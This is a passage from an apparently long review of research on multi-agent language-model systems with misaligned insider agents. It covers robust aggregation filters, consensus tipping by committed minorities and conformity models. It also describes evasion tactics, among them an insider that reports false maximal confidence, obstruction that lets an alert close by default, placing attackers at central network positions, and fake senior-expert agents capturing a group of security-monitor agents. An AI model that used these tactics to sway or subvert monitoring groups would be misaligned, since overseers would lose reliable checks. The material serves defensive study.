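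1. collects its neighbours' numbers and compares them with its own,
2. discards the $F$ largest of those above its own number, or all of them if there are fewer,
3. discards the $F$ smallest of those below its own number in the same way, and
4. replaces its number with a weighted average of its own and the ones that remain.

In symbols, if $J_i$ is the set containing member $i$ and its neighbours, $R_i$ the set it discards and $w_{ij}$ the weights, which are positive and sum to 1, the new number is

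$$x_i[t+1] = \sum_{j \in J_i \setminus R_i} w_{ij}\, x_j[t].$$

Suppose a member holds 20, its honest neighbours hold 18, 22 and 24, and a fourth neighbour claims 50. A plain average would move the member to 26.8, above every honest member's value. With $F = 1$, the member discards the highest and lowest values, 50 and 18, and averages 20, 22 and 24 to get 22. It loses one honest neighbour's value but doesn't need to identify which neighbour is lying.

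A liar can avoid the filter by claiming a less extreme number, but then it can do less harm. If a false number above the member's own survives, the member must have discarded $F$ others at least as high. At most $F$ neighbours lie, so at least one of these $F+1$ numbers is honest, and the false number is no higher than that one. The same holds in reverse for low numbers. The aligned members therefore always stay within the range of their starting numbers.

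Whether the honest members also converge depends on whose numbers each member can see. Two close-knit camps could each discard the other's numbers as extreme and never agree, even if every member has many connections. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) gives a condition that prevents this: of any two separate camps, at least one must contain a member with at least $2F+1$ neighbours outside that camp. Up to $F$ of these neighbours may be lying and the member may discard the numbers of another $F$, so the member still uses a number from at least one honest neighbour outside the camp.

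Anand and Pappas tested a version of the filter on language models. Software removed the highest and lowest proposals before the agents saw them, and the agents then chose their next numbers freely. Agreement rose to about 100%, even with more Byzantine agents than the classical bound allows. The filter also worked when the researchers overestimated the number of Byzantine agents. With the filter set for six, groups with zero, two and four Byzantine agents agreed in all ten of their runs, while unfiltered groups agreed in 60%, 30% and 20% of runs, respectively. The improvement with no Byzantine agents suggests that showing agents a narrower set of numbers helps in itself.

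This was an easy test, because the Byzantine agents had instructions to push towards the ends of the scale and did not know about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an adversary could evade the filter by proposing numbers inside the honest range. Such an adversary couldn't move the group to an extreme number, but it might keep the agents from agreeing on a number.

The larger difficulty is that most safety decisions are not numbers on a scale. LeBlanc and colleagues recommend their guarantee for cases where any value between the honest members' starting values is acceptable, such as sensors measuring the same temperature. If half of a medical team wants to give a full dose of a drug and the other half wants to give none, half a dose is within the range but may be worse than either.

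On a yes-or-no question, trimming does not change the result of a majority vote. If seven members vote yes and five vote no, removing two votes from each side leaves five against three, so yes still wins. Open-ended answers have no highest or lowest value, so they can't be trimmed until someone has scored them.

### Weighting answers by confidence

One way to put numbers on open-ended answers is to use how confident each agent is. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, proposed a method with three steps. Each agent gives an answer and a confidence $C_i$ between 0 and 1. It then adopts the answer of any neighbour that is more confident than itself. Finally, the group chooses the answer $r$ whose supporters $A_r$ have the highest average confidence,

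$$\arg\max_{r} \; \frac{1}{|A_r|} \sum_{i \in A_r} C_i,$$

and the number of supporters matters only if there is a tie.

The confidence can come from the agent's own report or from a *probe*, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right. In fully connected groups with six faulty members out of seven, using self-reported confidence raised average accuracy on mathematics from 70% to 90%, but on a safety test only from 25.7% to 30.0%. In some other arrangements it made the safety results worse. Using the probe raised accuracy on both tasks from 14.3%, where only the one good agent was right, to 100%. Each task had only ten questions. The researchers chose questions that strong models got right and weak models got wrong, so the results favour any method that can find the strongest model.

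A member can easily defeat the method by lying about its confidence. Suppose nine aligned agents judge a command dangerous with confidence 0.9, and an insider calls it harmless with confidence 1.0. Each aligned agent sees a more confident neighbour and adopts its answer, so the group unanimously approves the command. Adding aligned agents would not help unless one of them were equally certain. A plain majority vote on the first answers would have rejected the command by nine to one.

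*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this weakness. In the study, seven-member groups solved problems from a mathematics competition while one adversary always reported a confidence of 1.0. When all members could see each other, average accuracy fell from 61.9% to zero. A probe would be harder to fool, but the group would need trustworthy access to every member's internal activity, which it wouldn't have if an outsider ran one of the models.

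Their alternative is for each agent to score the answers it receives, using the same prompt with which it scores its own. The agent discards up to $F$ of the lowest-scoring answers that it rates below its own, then revises its answer in light of the rest. This adapts the idea behind W-MSR to text, except that the agent trims only from the bottom. In another test, four GPT-5.6-sol agents that solved every problem alone faced three adversaries. After six rounds they were right 10% of the time with confidence weighting and 93% of the time with their own scoring. The filter prevented most of the harm from discussion, but an immediate majority vote would have done better in this test. It would have been right every time, because the four agents were always right at first and outnumbered the adversaries.

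Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, separate scoring from answering. Evaluators rate each answer on five criteria, and the system combines their ratings by taking the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the ratings. A dishonest minority of evaluators can move this point only a limited distance. The design also avoids the repeated restarts that a series of bad leaders can force when members vote on one leader's proposal at a time.

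These methods protect how scores are combined, but the scores still come from language models reading text. If an insider writes an argument that convinces most evaluators, its median score will be high, and copies of one model are likely to find the same arguments convincing. Lee's adversaries reused a weak model's answers and did not tailor them to the agents scoring them, so the experiments do not show how well scoring works against a skilled persuader. Scoring is likely to work worst on judgements that an agent cannot check for itself.

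### What happens when nobody decides

A stalled group is harmless only if nothing dangerous happens when it makes no decision. Lamport and colleagues needed a default action because a traitorous commander might send no order and the lieutenants would still have to act, and they chose retreat. The default is part of the aggregation rule, and an insider that can only obstruct will succeed whenever the default is the outcome it wants.

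If a database stays in place until a group approves its deletion, obstruction delays the deletion. But if a security alert closes automatically when the reviewers fail to agree, an insider that wants it ignored only has to prevent agreement. The framework that keeps the first agent's solution when voting runs out of time has a similar weakness, because an insider that speaks first can get its solution adopted by preventing a decision.

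The safe default therefore depends on the decision. For an action that is hard to undo, such as deleting data or sending money, the safe default is usually to do nothing. A demanding quorum makes sense for these actions because obstruction can only delay them. For a warning sign, such as possible sepsis, doing nothing is the dangerous option, so a stalled group should raise the alarm. Some decisions have no safe default. If a hospital server may be compromised, leaving it on could expose patients' records, but switching it off could interrupt their care.

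Referring undecided cases to a person is often the best default, but it lets an obstructive insider use up that person's time. At the rates that Sun and colleagues measured, a group making 1,000 decisions a day would refer about 50 without an insider and 140 with one. The reviewer might then approve cases without reading them, or the organisation might lower the quorum to reduce the backlog, which would make it easier for an insider to get something dangerous approved.

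## How a persistent minority can tip a population

A misaligned minority may sway a large population by repeating one position for long enough, even without good arguments or the power to block a vote. Some of the other agents may start to follow, and each new follower makes the position look more popular to the rest. The tipping point, or *critical mass*, is the share of committed agents at which the whole population switches.

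### Committed minorities among people and language models

Researchers often measure tipping points with the *naming game*, a coordination game in which randomly paired players gain points if they pick the same name. No rule rewards agreement across the whole population, yet one name usually takes over. The researchers then add players who always use the same alternative name and see whether the others give up the established one.

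In a 2018 experiment with people by Damon Centola and colleagues, a committed minority could overturn a convention once it made up about 25% of the group. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) note in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* that the critical mass ranges from 10% to 40% in theoretical models and from 0.3% to 40% in studies of real social change. Given this spread, the 25% figure is best read as a result for one laboratory task.

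Flint Ashery and colleagues then had populations of language models play the game. The agents weren't told that they belonged to a population, and each saw only its last few encounters. An agent gained 100 points for every match and lost 50 for every mismatch. The researchers filled every agent's memory with successful uses of one name, either Q or M, and introduced committed agents that always used the other.

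The critical mass, or the share of committed agents needed to tip the population, ranged from 2% for Llama-3-70B to 67% for Llama-2-70B. In the Llama-3-70B population of 48 agents, one committed agent was enough. Populations of Llama-3.1-70B abandoned one of the two names even without committed agents.

Much of this range depends on which name the population starts with, because each model's habits favour one of the two. A lone agent may not show this preference. Llama-3.1-70B picks Q or M about equally often on its first turn. But if it has played M, then Q, and failed to match both times, it plays M next in 85% of cases. If it has played Q, then M, and failed both times, it plays Q next in only 45%. Over many encounters, small asymmetries like this make M much harder to dislodge than Q.

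Critics objected that the models might be repeating what they had read about such experiments during training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that populations developed a preference even when individual agents started without one. Familiarity with the game could explain why agents coordinate, but it less easily explains a preference for the name M over Q. Populations also reached a biased consensus when Flint Ashery and colleagues reworded the prompt and used random strings as names.

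### Group size and position in a network

The same team, Flint and colleagues, later varied the size of the population. To simulate more agents than they could practically run, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for each of the 1,365 possible memories, then simulated agents that chose words with those probabilities. Population size determined how reliably interaction amplified, created or reversed a preference. With GPT-4o and the words *White* and *African*, populations settled on *African* in 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and every run with 1,000.

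A word that gets ahead by chance can spread to everyone in a small population, but in a large one chance averages out and the model's biases determine the outcome. The outcome became certain with two agents for one combination of model and words, and with about 10,000 for another. Llama populations above a certain size never settled on either *old* or *young*, so size can also prevent agreement. A developer who tests ten agents could therefore miss a bias that is certain to appear among thousands.

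In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the same tables to measure the critical mass in populations of 10,000. The table gives the median critical mass over 11 word pairs when any agent can meet any other. It leaves out words that populations abandoned even without committed agents. The favoured word is the one that usually wins when agents start with empty memories.

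| Model | Committed share needed to overturn the favoured word | Committed share needed to overturn the other word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 23.0% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 26.2% |

In real systems, some agents interact with many more partners than others. On a network with a few highly connected agents, the median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they held random positions and 35% when they held the least-connected positions. An attacker who can choose where to place its agents therefore needs far fewer of them. But the critical mass varied enormously around these medians. In some cases between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough, and in others at least 95% of the population had to be committed.

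### Conformity against bias

One arbitrary name is as good as another, so these games can't show how a population treats a position its members have some reason to reject. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, came closer by testing nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Most pairs were political, such as gun control and gun rights, and a few were matters of taste, such as cats and dogs.

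Each population consisted of 50 copies of one model, and each agent held one of the two opinions. Software picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the other 49 agents' current opinions and asked which opinion it wanted to support. It then recorded the answer and picked another agent. The list was in random order with new names each time, and the agent did not see its own previous opinion or any arguments. The prompt did not ask it to agree with the others.

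The researchers described the state of the population by

$$m = \frac{N_a - N_b}{N},$$

with $N_a$ of the $N$ agents supporting opinion A and the other $N_b$ supporting opinion B. At $m = 1$ everyone supports A, at $m = -1$ everyone supports B, and at $m = 0$ the population is evenly divided.

In one test, agents chose between "gender self-identification" (A) and "biological sex classification" (B). Populations of Gemma 3 27B that started evenly divided always moved to A. When 35 of the 50 agents started with B ($m = -0.4$), some populations moved to A and others to B. When 45 started with B ($m = -0.8$), nearly every agent ended up supporting B in virtually all populations. The model was the same each time, so the starting majority must have made the difference. For some other questions and models, the starting majority didn't change the outcome. Gemma populations always moved to renewable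 energy over fossil fuels, and populations of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B moved to gender self-identification from every starting point.

To explain the difference, De Marzo and colleagues measured how often an agent chose A at each value of $m$. For almost all models and opinions, the results fitted the same curve:

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\right).$$

The function $\tanh$ rises smoothly from $-1$ to $1$, so $P$ rises from 0 to 1. The number $\beta$ measures conformity. At $\beta = 0$ the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, its choice depends more sharply on the majority. The number $h$ measures bias, and the agent leans towards A when $h$ is positive.

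An agent with $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.2$ chooses A 69% of the time when its peers are evenly divided, but only 8% of the time when nine in ten support B ($m = -0.8$). Although its bias is the same in both cases, the majority outweighs it in the second.

The curve kept its shape with five different prompts, in populations of 20 to 500, and at sampling temperatures between 0.1 and 0.5, which control how random a model's output is. The fitted numbers shifted somewhat, though. In larger populations, conformity tended to stay the same or rise, while bias tended to fall.

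### When a population can stay on the side it does not favour

The curve predicts where a population will settle. An agent that updates its opinion contributes $+1$ to the count with probability $P(m)$ and $-1$ otherwise, which averages $2P(m) - 1 = \tanh[\beta(m+h)]$. The population stops drifting when this average equals its current state:

$$m = \tanh[\beta(m+h)].$$

With $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.2$, the equation has three solutions. At $m \approx 0.98$, about 99% of agents support A, the opinion they favour. At $m \approx -0.87$, about 94% support B. The population can stay in either of these states, and the third solution, $m \approx -0.43$, separates them. If more than about 71% of agents start with B, the population drifts towards B, and if fewer do, it drifts towards A.

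A stronger bias makes it harder to stay on B. As $h$ grows, the dividing line and the resting point near B move towards each other until they meet and disappear. At that moment the curve $\tanh[\beta(m+h)]$ just touches the straight line $m$, so both have the same slope. The line's slope is 1. The curve's slope is $\beta(1 - \tanh^2[\beta(m+h)])$, which equals $\beta(1 - m^2)$ because the two meet there. Setting this to 1 gives $m = -s$, with

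$$s = \sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{\beta}}.$$

This value exists only if $\beta$ is at least 1. A population with weaker conformity always returns to the side it favours. Substituting $m = -s$ into the equation for the resting points gives $-s = \tanh[\beta(h_c - s)]$, and solving for the critical bias gives

$$h_c = s - \frac{\operatorname{artanh}(s)}{\beta}.$$

For $\beta = 2$, $s$ is about 0.707 and $\operatorname{artanh}(s)$ about 0.881, so $h_c \approx 0.707 - 0.441 \approx 0.27$. A population can stay on the side the bias does not favour only if the bias is below about 0.27.

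A bias just below the critical value can be a strong preference. At $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.27$, an agent chooses A about 74% of the time when its peers are evenly divided. At $\beta = 4$, the critical bias is about 0.54, and an agent with that bias chooses A almost 99% of the time under the same condition. Agents that look nearly unanimous in a neutral test could therefore still get stuck on the opposite opinion if they conform strongly enough.

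De Marzo and colleagues checked the boundary by starting populations with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. They ran ten simulations for each of 20 randomly chosen opinion pairs per model. For pairs inside the boundary, populations mostly stayed on the disfavoured side, and for pairs outside it, they returned to the favoured side. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell inside the boundary for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The researchers ran the last two with little or no reasoning before the answer, so their figures may not apply when the same models reason more.

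### Tipping and hysteresis

Committed agents change the population by changing what the others see. Suppose $N_s$ agents that always support B join $N$ regular agents, and let $z = N_s/N$. The regular agents respond to the overall state $m_{\text{tot}}$, which includes the committed agents, and the new resting points satisfy

$$m_{\text{tot}} = \tanh[\beta(m_{\text{tot}} + h)] + z(-1 - m_{\text{tot}}).$$

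As $z$ grows, the resting point near A moves only a little at first. At a critical value $z_c$ it disappears, just as the resting point near B did when the bias became too strong, and the regular agents switch to B. The switch is abrupt because each agent that changes its opinion adds to the pressure on the rest.

If the attackers then leave, the regular agents may not switch back. They now see one another supporting B, and if the bias is below $h_c$, that majority can sustain itself. The attack still has an effect through the agents' current opinions, even though no agent remembers it. This dependence on history is called *hysteresis*. To measure it, De Marzo and colleagues gradually replaced committed supporters of B with committed supporters of A, then reversed the process. With the same mix of committed agents, the population could hold either opinion, depending on which side had been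 pushing it before.

The paper's summary calls such a shift irreversible, but "long-lived" would be more accurate. In the model, a run of chance answers can carry a finite population back over the dividing line, although this could take extremely long in a large population. The claim also holds only inside the boundary and as long as nobody intervenes. In Magistrali and Shani's security-monitoring task, by contrast, a population could recover after the attackers left.

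### How many attackers it takes

De Marzo and colleagues added 35 committed agents to switch 50 regular Gemma agents from gender self-identification to biological sex classification. The committed agents made up 41% of the enlarged population, which does not fit well with the paper's claim that "small numbers of adversarial agents" can tip a population. On renewable energy, the researchers added 225 committed agents, or 82% of the total, and the population still returned to its original opinion after those agents left.

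Fewer than 35 attackers would probably have been enough, since populations also switched on the gender question in the hysteresis test, which never used more than 30. But even 30 attackers would make up 37.5% of a population with 50 regular agents. If the 25% threshold found among people applied here, about 17 attackers would be enough to tip those 50 agents.

The paper also says that fewer than 10% can suffice in some cases and attributes this to opinion pairs deep inside the boundary, but its formula implies the opposite. The table shows how many committed agents the formula requires for 50 regular agents that favour A.

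| Conformity $\beta$ | Bias $h$ | Attackers needed to tip the population from A to B | Committed agents needed to tip it back to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 15 (23% of the total) | 6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 20 (29%) | 3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 34 (40%) | 12 |

These figures ignore chance fluctuations, which would let somewhat smaller minorities succeed in a real population of 50. They still show that stronger conformity makes the population harder to tip, because the regular agents reinforce one another's opinion, and harder to bring back afterwards. An attack can succeed with less than 10% of the total only if conformity is fairly weak, with $\beta$ below about 1.6. The formula also gives very low thresholds when committed agents push a population back towards the opinion it favours. De Marzo and colleagues don't say whether the population moved towards or away from that opinion in their smallest cases.

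In the second row, 20 attackers could tip the population, but three committed supporters of A could later bring it back. A few agents instructed never to abandon the safe option might therefore be enough to protect a population, provided that the option they support really is the safe one.

An attacker may need only a few agents if it can make them look numerous. Regular agents respond to the opinions they see, so a few accounts that post constantly could have the effect of a much larger group. An attacker who controls the list of peers' opinions could even invent the whole majority, as Hu and Qu did with six imaginary reviewers.

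More capable models may be more susceptible to this kind of pressure. In the three families where De Marzo and colleagues compared two sizes, the larger model usually conformed more, although the difference was large only for Qwen2.5. In earlier work by De Marzo, reported in ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, more capable models generally kept a consensus in larger groups, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so with 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. According to the formula, such populations would take more attackers to tip but would be harder to tip back.

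### Small biases in short debates

Attackers aren't necessary for a population to settle on a bad position, because a shared bias can start the process. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, extended the same physics to groups of three to ten agents that debate for a few rounds. In this model, each option $\sigma$ has a cost for agent $i$,

$$\mathcal{H}_i(\sigma) = -\lambda_i \sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}\,\phi(\sigma, \sigma_j) - h_i^{\text{neutral}}(\sigma) - h_i^{\text{bias}}(\sigma),$$

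and the agent chooses it with probability proportional to $e^{-\mathcal{H}_i(\sigma)/T}$. Here $\lambda_i$ is the agent's conformity, $J_{ij}$ is 1 if it can see agent $j$'s choice $\sigma_j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\phi$ is larger when the two choices agree. The two $h$ terms separate the pull of the correct answer from the pull of the model's systematic bias. The temperature $T$ is the amount of randomness. With two options and a large group in which everyone sees everyone, the choice probabilities follow the same $\tanh$ curve.

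The model predicts that once conformity is strong enough relative to randomness, even a slight bias can determine what the group agrees on. This change happens abruptly at a critical level of conformity in an infinitely large group, but more gradually in a group of six or ten.

Okawa tested this on two realistic tasks. Ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents chose stock portfolios, and six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged which of two answers was better. At temperatures below 0.5, a modest initial preference for American shares became a consensus within one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5 judges came to agree in favour of answers written by GPT-3.5. Portfolio returns and the judges' agreement with human judges also fell. At temperatures such as 0.8 and 1.4, the groups resisted their initial bias better. Mixing different agents also made the shift less sharp.

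De Marzo and colleagues found that temperature made little difference, but they tested nothing above 0.5. Okawa found that biased consensus formed easily at those temperatures, so the two results are compatible. It would be useful to know whether the tipping points De Marzo and colleagues found also move at higher temperatures, since an operator can change temperature without retraining the model.

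### Misaligned by whose standard

Okawa could compare the groups' choices with market returns and human judgements, but De Marzo and colleagues had no such outside standard. They call a population misaligned when it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start, so a population that leans towards coffee is misaligned if it settles on tea. Flint and colleagues use the word in a similarly narrow sense.

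Many of Gemma's opinion pairs are political questions on which reasonable people disagree. If the model's own lean is the worse of the two options, the "misaligned" state is an improvement. The finding that most of the pairs lie inside the boundary therefore does not mean that most harmful positions could take hold in a Gemma population.

The opinion pairs also give little evidence of how strongly models lean against plainly dangerous acts, because none of them offers a choice like deleting a hospital's records. Safety training may produce a much larger $h$ on such a question than on gun control. If so, a population would be more likely to behave as Gemma did on renewable energy, returning to its preferred side after the attackers left. But the example with $\beta = 4$ shows that a strong preference does not guarantee that it will return. We would need to measure both the population's bias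 and its conformity on the dangerous question itself to know whether it is safe.

### Agreement that comes from shared priors

A second objection is that agents may agree without influencing one another. Copies of one model share *priors*, the preferences they acquired in training, so they would often give the same answer alone. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) notes that a population may move towards one side because of persuasion or because that side was already closer to the model's default.

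*Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) shows that agreement alone is poor evidence of conformity. Agents on a grid saw the yes-or-no states of their four neighbours and chose a state of their own. The populations often reached near-complete agreement, but mostly because the models preferred one of the two words. At the lowest temperature, Llama 3.1 8B showed the strongest neighbour influence of the three models, but the fitted numbers imply that an agent would still give its preferred answer about 94% of the time when all four neighbours held the other one. These were small models answering a question with no content, so the result doesn't show that larger models ignore their peers on real questions.

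Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, offers a way to tell the two apart. Start groups at different average opinions and see whether the starting point affects where they end. If $m_0$ is now the group's initial average on a scale from 0 to 100 and $p$ is the answer the model's prior pulls towards, the final average is

$$m^* = (1 - \kappa)\,m_0 + \kappa p.$$

When $\kappa$ is 0, the group averages its members' views. When it is 1, the group ends at the model's prior wherever it began.

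On debatable topics such as remote work and nuclear power, groups of each of the four models Yang tested ended within about one point of their initial average. On the claim that the Earth is flat, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 groups ended about 46 points lower than averaging would have left them, and DeepSeek groups about 18 points lower. Gemini groups averaged even on this claim.

Yang calls the pull towards the prior an artefact, because it can make a group look as though its members had persuaded one another. But the pull is often good for safety, because a group that rejects a false claim whatever its members' initial opinions should be hard to tip. If a group instead averages its members' opinions on everything, a committed minority has a way to influence it even on settled facts.

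The objection that models agree because they share priors is therefore strong against studies that observe only agreement, but weaker against the main result of De Marzo and colleagues. Their populations could settle on the opinion the model did not favour, even though a shared prior would have pulled them towards the other one, and the outcome depended on where they started.

The same conformity is less certain in a real discussion, because De Marzo's agents saw only a list of opinions and could not argue. When Yang had groups of six agents discuss an issue in ordinary language, Claude and GPT-5.5 groups converged, but members of DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups still held widely different opinions at the end. How strongly a model responded to a single neighbour's number did not reliably predict whether its groups would converge, since DeepSeek responded most and Claude least. To estimate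 a population's tipping point, a developer would therefore have to measure conformity in the kind of exchange the agents will have once deployed.

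## Whether capture can be forecast and whether it lasts

A developer could learn how a population responds to attackers by adding some and watching, but would have to repeat the test for each number of attackers. Magistrali and Shani instead predicted the response from logs of how the population behaved before any attack. They also removed the attackers to see whether their influence lasted. On average, the populations drifted back towards their earlier behaviour, whereas some of the opinion populations that De Marzo and colleagues studied stayed on the attackers' side.

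### Twelve monitors and one alert

Every agent in the study runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and acts as a security analyst. Throughout a run, all twelve agents see the same alert about data leaving the network soon after someone changed a permission. Each agent either escalates the alert, which keeps it open for investigation, or dismisses it as harmless.

In each round, software draws 12 random pairs, so an agent makes two decisions per round on average. Partners choose without seeing each other's current choice. Each agent then stores both choices and the partner's role in a memory that holds its last five encounters. The prompt awards 100 points for matching a partner and deducts 50 for differing, but it also tells agents to escalate when material uncertainty remains. No agent sees a tally for the whole population, so agents influence each other only through these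 memories.

All agents are aligned for the first 15 rounds. The researchers then replace $k$ of them with committed agents, which always dismiss. In the main tests, these attackers appear as senior experts and give the same justification for every dismissal, such as that they checked the access logs and found a false alarm. The population counts as captured when at least 75% of the aligned agents' latest choices are dismissals for three rounds in a row.

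The main alert is deliberately borderline. The data went to an approved backup vendor, the amount sent is similar to earlier jobs, and a log line that was missing at first has since arrived and matches. Dismissing this alert is defensible, so a rise in dismissals measures the attackers' influence, not the harm they do.

### From an attack-free log to a forecast

The forecast starts with $g(d)$, the average probability that an agent dismisses when $d$ of the five partner choices in its memory are dismissals. Magistrali and Shani calculated $g(d)$ from the attack-free rounds of twelve runs. Even without attackers, $d$ varied because an agent sometimes met several dismissing partners in a row by chance.

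Attackers change how often agents remember dismissals. If the aligned agents dismiss at rate $m$, the chance that a remembered partner dismissed is

$$\phi = \frac{(N-k)m + k}{N}.$$

With $N = 12$, $k = 4$ and $m = 0.65$, this gives $(8 \times 0.65 + 4)/12$, or about 0.77. (The formula counts an agent among its own possible partners. Leaving it out gives 0.78.)

The next step treats the five remembered choices as independent, so that $d$ follows a binomial distribution. At $\phi = 0.77$, an agent remembers five dismissals 26% of the time, four 40%, three 25% and fewer 9%. Weighting $g(d)$ by these shares gives the rate at which the aligned agents would now dismiss:

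$$F(m) = \sum_{d=0}^{5} \binom{5}{d} \phi^d (1-\phi)^{5-d} g(d).$$

This new rate changes what agents remember, which changes the rate again. The forecast is therefore the rate $m^*$ that the formula returns unchanged, $F(m^*) = m^*$. We can find it by putting each new rate back into the formula until the rate stops changing. For four attackers, it settles at 0.654.

The researchers published the whole curve $g(d)$ for a second alert, which is the same as the first except that the log line is still missing. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the binomial formula to that curve, with each agent excluded from its own pool of partners.

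| Dismissals remembered | Dismissal rate $g(d)$ | Share of memories, no attackers | Share of memories, six attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.8% | 24.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 22.3% | 39.8% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 26.6% | 25.8% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 34.7% | 8.4% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 49.0% | 1.4% | 40.1% |
| 5 | 66.1% | 0.1% | 25.7% |

Averaging the second column with each set of weights gives a dismissal rate of about 25% without attackers and 48% with six. The agents follow the same curve in both cases and differ only in their memories.

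### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main alert, the researchers recorded their predictions before running the attacks with two, four and five attackers. They had already seen the results for one, three and six attackers when they chose this type of model, so the predictions tested it only on new numbers of attackers.

| Attackers | Forecast dismissal rate | Measured rate (four runs) |
|---|---|---|
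| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

All three errors are below 0.008. The researchers had set a tolerance of 0.05, but they point out that a constant guess of 0.65 would also have met it. The average error is more informative, at 0.006 for the forecast and 0.029 for the constant guess. Nobody would have known to guess 0.65 without first seeing some attacks. Predicting that the attack-free rate would continue gave an average error of 0.11.

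I would not, however, read the errors as a measure of the method's precision.

With two attackers, the agents dismissed more often than $g(d)$ implied for what they remembered, and the binomial formula misjudged what they remembered. Alone, the first mistake would have made the forecast 2.8 points too low and the second 2.1 points too high, so they nearly cancelled. When the researchers repeated the four-attacker test on other hardware and software, with slightly different averaging, they measured 63.3%, a change larger than any of the three errors. That second series included populations of 24 and 48 agents. Every forecast in it was within 0.05 of the measured value, but those for attacked populations were all about three points too high.

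The forecast was less accurate for the second alert. With six attackers, the aligned agents' dismissal rate was 59.6% by the end of a 30-round attack, compared with a forecast of 47.8%. The table suggests one reason. Under attack, about two thirds of memories should contain four or five dismissals, but the attack-free log held only 97 decisions with four and 11 with five. A developer would most like to vouch for a population that rarely dismisses, but that population's log contains the least evidence about how it would respond to many dismissals. In the researchers' simulations of an artificial population, a log that missed the steep part of the response also produced a flat forecast.

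Testing a single agent would take less compute, but it worked poorly on the main alert. Magistrali and Shani gave a lone agent made-up histories and used its answers to forecast the attack-free dismissal rate, which they overestimated by 18 points.

The method could not be applied to the other model families tested, because their answers to each alert hardly varied. Qwen2.5-7B and 14B almost never dismissed the two most suspicious of six alerts and almost always dismissed the other four. Phi-4 and Gemma-3-4B were nearly as rigid. With dismissal rates this close to 0 or 1, there is no curve to measure. These models might be immune to peer influence, or they might change their answers on an alert closer to their own threshold for dismissing it.

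### Two similar alerts and one firm rule

Lone agents judged the alerts with the late and the missing log line almost alike, but groups judged them very differently. Alone, an agent dismissed the alert with the missing line slightly more often (38.8% against 34.5%), although the case for dismissing it is weaker. Groups sensibly dismissed it less often than the alert with the late line, at roughly 26% against 54%, but a single minor log line hardly justifies doubling the rate.

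Feedback between agents can't be the whole explanation, because it would enlarge a small difference but not reverse it. Near the attack-free rate, the fitted curve has a slope of 0.47, so feedback would multiply the difference by about $1/(1 - 0.47)$, or 1.9. A history of encounters must also change how the model responds to the alert. The lone judgements are also unreliable, since the gap between them disappears when the prompt lists dismissal first.

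Neither alert has a right answer, so the researchers wrote another with an explicit rule to escalate if any required audit record is missing or any external transfer remains unverified. Both conditions were true in this alert, and no run ended in capture. A lone agent dismissed the alert less than 0.2% of the time, and a group of aligned agents did so 1.1% of the time. The aligned agents' dismissal rate was still 1.1% with six silent attackers present, and 4.9% with six attackers that argued.

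The rule held well even with half the population working against it, but the attackers appeared as ordinary peers, so the test left out the pressure that apparent senior experts could add. The 1% forecast missed most of the effect of arguing because an attack-free log contains no attackers' arguments. A rate of 4.9% could also matter a great deal under some aggregation rules. If the twelve agents voted and a majority closed the alert, the six attackers would need only one aligned agent to join them. With six aligned agents deciding independently, at least one would join about 26% of the time.

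### Showing agents each other's reasons

In the standard set-up, an agent remembers what an aligned partner chose but not why. In the first test, adding the partner's one-sentence reason seemed to help agents resist an attacker's argument. With reasons hidden, three arguing attackers raised the dismissal rate for the alert with the missing line from 25.5% to 46.7%. With reasons visible, the rate went from 42.9% to 40.8%. The attack had a smaller effect with visible reasons in all eight pairs of runs.

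This result is less encouraging than it seems, because populations that shared reasons already dismissed the alert 42.9% of the time before any attacker arrived, almost as often as populations that did not share reasons dismissed it under attack.

A second test, on the main alert, separated the two effects. After 15 attack-free rounds, the researchers ran each population forward twice from the same state, once with six attackers and once without. They also added a control that replaced the reasons with random words of the same length.

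| What agents see | Dismissals, no attack | Dismissals, attack | Increase | Runs captured under attack | Mean rounds to capture (capped at 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 55.9% | 69.9% | 14.0 points | 6 of 6 | 19.7 |
| Real reasons | 62.0% | 64.8% | 2.8 points | 6 of 6 | 16.5 |
| Random words | 37.1% | 51.0% | 14.0 points | 1 of 6 | 55.5 |

Real reasons removed most of the attackers' added effect. They also brought the population so close to the threshold that five of the six runs were captured with no attackers. Magistrali and Shani had predicted that real reasons would delay capture more than random words, but capture came 39 rounds earlier. Random words may have kept dismissals low because the prompt tells agents to escalate when in doubt, and gibberish in the record looks like a reason for doubt.

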